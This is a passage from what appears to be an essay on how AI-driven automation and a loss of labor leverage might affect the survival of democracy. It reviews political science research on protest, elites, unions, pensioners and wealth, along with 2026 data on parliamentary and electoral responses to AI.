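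More recent research suggests that the effectiveness of protest varies over time. *Only a Moment in Time?* (Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues, 2026) examined mass movements of at least 1,000 people between 1900 and 2019. It found that such movements made a transition to democracy more likely from the early 1980s to the mid-2010s, but found no detectable effect before or after. It also cites a finding that nonviolent movements achieved their aims more than 65 percent of the time in the 1990s but only 34 percent of the time after 2010.

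Dahl and colleagues studied movements of all kinds, so workers' movements may have done better than average. Still, their result is a reason not to assume that disruption always leads to democracy. They could not explain the decline by where protests happened, who took part or how much governments used repression. They suspect that changes in rulers' incentives and in international politics mattered more. A strike could therefore do as much damage as before and still be less likely to bring democracy.

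Protest can also bring change toward autocracy. A policy brief from V-Dem, a research project that measures democracy around the world, reports work by Djuve and Knutsen on regime changes led by people already in power. The yearly chance of such a change, whether toward autocracy or democracy, rises from under 2 percent to between 3 and 5 percent after mass mobilization.

### When elites act first

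Many political scientists think that rivalries within the elite explain transitions to democracy better than pressure from workers does. *Labor and Democratization* (Collier and Mahoney 1995) compared eleven transitions in Europe and Latin America between 1848 and 1931 with seven between 1976 and 1989. It found that workers had played a smaller part in the earlier transitions than many historians believed. Switzerland became a democracy in 1848, before it had any industrial labor organizations. In Italy, Prime Minister Giovanni Giolitti extended the vote in 1912 while seeking support for a war in Libya.

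Elites sometimes extended the vote to beat their rivals. Conservatives in several European countries favored giving poorer men the vote because they expected to control how those men voted. Where parties compete for people's votes like this, they need those votes whether or not the economy needs those people's work. That would be reassuring after a plateau in automation, provided that no party could win by abolishing electoral competition.

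Workers had more influence in the later transitions. In all seven countries, including Spain, Brazil and Chile, the labor movement openly demanded democracy, and in some of them its protests helped make the dictatorship unable to govern. Collier and Mahoney criticize other scholars for overlooking this. So labor leverage appears to be one way countries become democratic, but several did so without it.

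Needing people's work can even be a reason to deny them rights. *Landowners and Democracy* examines the long-standing claim that landowners who depend on a large labor force are especially hostile to democracy. These landowners need to keep wages low and workers unable to leave, and workers who could vote might change both. In an extreme example, plantations in the American South depended on Black workers before and after the Civil War, yet those workers had no rights under slavery, and most of them lost the vote soon after gaining it. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and fewer than 1,400 in 1904.

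Southern elites also had a less direct way to limit what the vote could do. *Slavery, Reconstruction, and Bureaucratic Capacity in the American South* (2020) argues that elites can respond to newly enfranchised voters by weakening the bureaucracy that collects taxes, so that later governments cannot redistribute much. It finds that while the federal government oversaw the South, taxes per person were higher where slavery had been more extensive.

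Black workers in Louisiana could have done enormous damage by refusing to work, but violence, debt and poverty made a refusal very unlikely. If AI leaves people with essential work but makes them easy to watch and punish, the powerful may coerce the workers they depend on instead of making concessions to them.

### When workers do not want democracy

Workers who have leverage may not use it for democracy. In *Contingent Democrats* (2000), the political scientist Eva Bellin argues that organized labor supports democracy only when that serves its material interests. Unions are less enthusiastic when they rely on the state for money, legal privileges or wages above what they could win for themselves. They are also less enthusiastic when their members are much better off than the rest of the population, and so have little interest in a government that answers to the poor.

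Bellin applies this to several countries that industrialized late:

| Country | Position of organized labor | Attitude to democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Dependent on the state and privileged | Opposed or reluctant |
| Tunisia | Dependent on the state and privileged | Opposed or reluctant |
| Egypt | Dependent on the state but less privileged | Ambivalent |
| South Korea | More independent and not privileged | Strongly in favor |
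| Zambia | More independent and not privileged | Strongly in favor |

The workers with the most leverage after a plateau might resemble Mexico's unions more than Korea's. If a few thousand grid engineers earned ten times the average wage, they could lose a lot from redistribution. But Bellin's theory also gives some reason for hope, because privilege does the most harm when it comes from political favors. Engineers who earned a lot because nobody could replace them would have less to fear from offending the government.

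Bellin acknowledges that so few cases cannot prove the theory, and later events in Tunisia complicated it. In 2011 local branches of the country's main union federation helped bring down the dictator, and in 2015 the federation shared a Nobel Peace Prize for helping the transition to democracy. But in July 2021 President Kais Saied suspended parliament and began ruling largely by decree. The federation still had hundreds of thousands of members but did not prevent this. Tunisian workers had enough leverage to help win democracy, but they either had too little to protect it or were not willing enough to use what they had.

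### What keeps a democracy in place

Von Knebel's review explains the rise and the survival of democracy separately. It attributes the rise mainly to growing equality, governments' need for large armies and employers' need for educated workers. It attributes survival to three advantages over dictatorships: democracies have tended to grow faster, win more of their wars and use information better. For example, one study found that becoming a democracy raises income per person by about 20 percent in the long run.

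Labor leverage is not one of these reasons for survival. But von Knebel expects AI to weaken all three advantages. If AI does most of the inventing, free societies may no longer invent more than dictatorships, and a dictator with good AI could process information that overwhelmed Soviet planners. After a plateau, democracies would keep more of their advantage in innovation, because people would still have to do some of the research, but existing AI could already help a dictator sort through information.

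Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main force behind democratization. That would seriously weaken Acemoglu and Robinson's argument, but the evidence for it is weak. Most of it concerns guns. Countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic, and Libya's well-armed population still needed NATO air power to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. But unarmed citizens can also threaten a government, with a general strike or a crowd in the capital. The review also covers only transitions that rulers started or assisted, which leaves out the revolutions in which fear would be easiest to see.

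Wealth is a better-documented protection. Boix reports that 69 democracies broke down between 1800 and 2007. Half had incomes below $2,500 per person, a third had between $2,500 and $5,000, and none had more than $10,000. One explanation is that rich people in rich countries can pay higher taxes without much hardship, so they have less reason to risk a coup.

This record may not apply to a heavily automated economy. Rich democracies became rich when their economies needed most adults to work, so their wealth and their workers' leverage grew together. The record also ends in 2007. V-Dem stopped counting Hungary as a democracy in its 2020 report, although Hungary was much richer than the democracies the record shows to be at risk. Von Knebel cites a study which found that economic development makes a democracy less likely to start declining but does not help to stop a decline once it has begun,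 and that only about a fifth of declining democracies recover before breaking down.

Kadivar (2018), in *Mass Mobilization and the Durability of New Democracies*, studied 112 young democracies and found that those born from longer periods of mass protest were more likely to survive. Long campaigns force people to build organizations, which can later supply leaders and hold the new government to account. On this view, labor leverage could protect democracy for decades after the strikes that won it, because unions and parties would remain.

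In *Behind the Throne*, Knutsen, Dahlum and colleagues (2025) asked roughly 1,000 experts which groups' support some 2,000 regimes since 1789 had needed to stay in power. *Behind the Throne* names the urban middle class as one important group whose loss of support would put a modern, developed democracy at risk. Many members of this class do office work, which by late 2026 AI could do better than manual work. But a group can also support or threaten a regime with money, knowledge or protest, and an accountant who loses a job to AI keeps some of these other resources, at least for a while.

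Elites may also protect democracy for their own reasons. In *Inequality and Democratic Survival*, Ansell and Samuels (2015) argue that democracy lasts when competing groups of rich people need rules to protect them from one another. They link democratic collapse to unequal ownership of land. In *Why Inequality Does Not Undermine Democracy*, Ansell and Samuels (2018) find no support for the common belief that economic inequality damages the quality of democracy. If they are right, a fall in the labor share would be less dangerous than Garfinkel's argument suggests, as long as the owners of AI had rivals. But elites could preserve courts and elections that protect their property while ordinary voters lost most of their influence.

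### Pensioners and the decline of factory work

Pensioners are a problem for the idea that political influence depends on labor. Most have no work to withhold, yet governments treat them carefully. Since 2011, British governments have generally raised the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, wage growth and 2.5 percent. In 1988 the US Congress expanded health insurance for older people and made the better-off among them pay for it. Their protests led Congress to repeal most of the law the following year.

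Older people vote at high rates. In the 2020 American election, 76 percent of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with 51 percent of those aged 18 to 24. Older people also have time to organize. Younger people sympathize with them because most younger people have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves.

One reply is that pensioners benefit from a democracy that other people's labor sustains. Workers' leverage deters anyone from abolishing the elections in which pensioners vote, and workers also have a direct interest in pensions. If everyone lived like a pensioner, no workers would be left to sustain democracy. This reply is plausible, but pensioners' influence is not by itself evidence for it.

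Protests in Russia suggest that people without jobs can put some pressure on a government even where elections offer little protection. In January 2005, a month after Freedom House downgraded Russia to "not free", thousands of pensioners protested and blocked roads because the government had replaced free transport and other benefits with small cash payments. The government brought forward a pension increase, and many regions restored cheap travel. The pensioners won money but no political rights, as Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts when a threat is real but limited.

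The decline of industrial work is harder to explain away because it affected the jobs that Usmani counts. Boix reports that manufacturing provided over a fifth of European jobs in 1970 and less than a tenth by the mid-2010s. Union membership fell from about a third of American workers after the Second World War to around 10 percent. Yet nearly all the rich democracies of 1970 still hold competitive elections. In November 2026, American voters took both houses of Congress from the president's party.

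Borretti answers that the shrinking group of people who do material work can still bring a country to a halt. Others deny that democracy survived unharmed. *Democracy's Morbid Symptoms* (2019) argues that the decline of organized labor coincided with extreme inequality, weaker democratic politics and the return of the nationalist right. This may be partly true, but in Sweden, where unions remain strong, a nationalist party came second in the 2022 election.

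Rights may also outlast the conditions that produced them. *Capitalist Development and Democracy* (1992) is one of the main books crediting the working class with democracy. Evelyne Huber and John Stephens, who co-wrote it, described it three decades later in the newsletter Democracy and Autocracy as "very much a book about democracy in the industrial age", though they think some of its main arguments still hold. People who have voted all their lives expect to go on voting, and officials, judges and parties have built their careers on elections. This can make democracy hard to abolish even when few people could stop the economy by refusing to work.

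The survival of rich democracies is therefore good evidence that rights do not fade in step with industrial employment, but weaker evidence that rights could survive the loss of all labor leverage, which no rich democracy has experienced. Partial automation resembles the past fifty years more than full automation does, so this record is more reassuring if automation stays partial than if it leads to the world Garfinkel describes.

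### Using the vote while leverage lasts

Voting avoids some of the problems that make strikes difficult. It takes an hour and doesn't require giving up a month's pay, and an unemployed person's vote counts as much as an electrician's. Boix argues that elections help democracies correct themselves, because politicians who ignore the damage from a new technology risk losing office. Voters can demand retraining, higher taxes on capital or even laws that block some uses of AI. Boix thinks this correction could keep rich democracies stable if AI replaces everyone except highly skilled workers, though he is much less hopeful about poorer countries.

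Politicians had begun to respond by 2026, but mostly by promoting AI. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, searched more than 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026 for terms related to AI and automation. They then used an AI model to classify the 19,411 speeches that contained such terms. Speeches about AI and work rose from about 0.2 to 0.6 percent of the total. The table shows how often speakers mentioned each kind of response, along with its probable effect on labor leverage:

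| Response | Share of mentions | Probable effect on labor leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging adoption and investment | 55.2% | Faster loss for workers whom existing AI can replace |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | Some protection, especially from rules that strengthen workers' voice |
| Training | 20.6% | A gain if people learn work that machines cannot do |
| Compensation, such as basic income | 2.3% | Little, except that savings make it easier to strike |

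Parties disagreed mainly about whether AI threatens workers. Radical-left parties described AI as a threat in about 90 percent of the speeches in which they took a view, while liberal, conservative and radical-right parties described it as an opportunity in at least 80 percent of theirs. Social democrats were divided. Parties in government were more favorable to AI than parties in opposition, so a party that campaigns for restrictions may lose interest in them after it wins.

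American voters heard much more about AI in the 2026 midterm campaign. The law firm WilmerHale reports in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026) that candidates from both parties talked about job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) concludes that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, and groups that favored AI safety did well.

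Money could still weaken the vote over time. According to Boix, the richest 0.01 percent of American households gave 10 to 15 percent of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s and 40 percent in 2012. Unions gave about as much as these households in the 1980s but only a quarter as much in 2012. Partial automation could widen this gap by increasing income from capital and reducing the number of union members.

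Voters who feel threatened might also turn against democratic institutions. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. People who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more pessimistic about politics and more likely to think the system was rigged. The link was strongest among those who valued their work for its purpose, companionship or status, so replacing their income might not restore their trust. The survey can't show whether fear of AI caused these views, but earlier studies have found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to support radical-right parties. Chueri and Törnberg found that those parties mostly want to speed up AI adoption.

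Acemoglu and Robinson's model suggests that citizens should act early, using their votes and remaining leverage to obtain protections that are hard to reverse. A government's promise to look after people who have lost their leverage is no more credible than an old elite's promise to keep paying after a revolt has passed. Such protections could include a constitutional right to strike, limits on political donations, and laws that require human approval for arrests or election results.

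Such protections would be easier to defend if AI progress plateaued. If AI kept improving, citizens could pass a law and lose the means to enforce it ten years later. If it stalled, their leverage would fall while firms and governments adopted existing systems, then stop falling. The people who still did essential work could strike to defend the law, if they were willing and could organize. Voters could make this more likely by legally protecting solidarity and political strikes. A basic income would make a long strike easier to afford, but only if the government could not cut off the strikers' payments.
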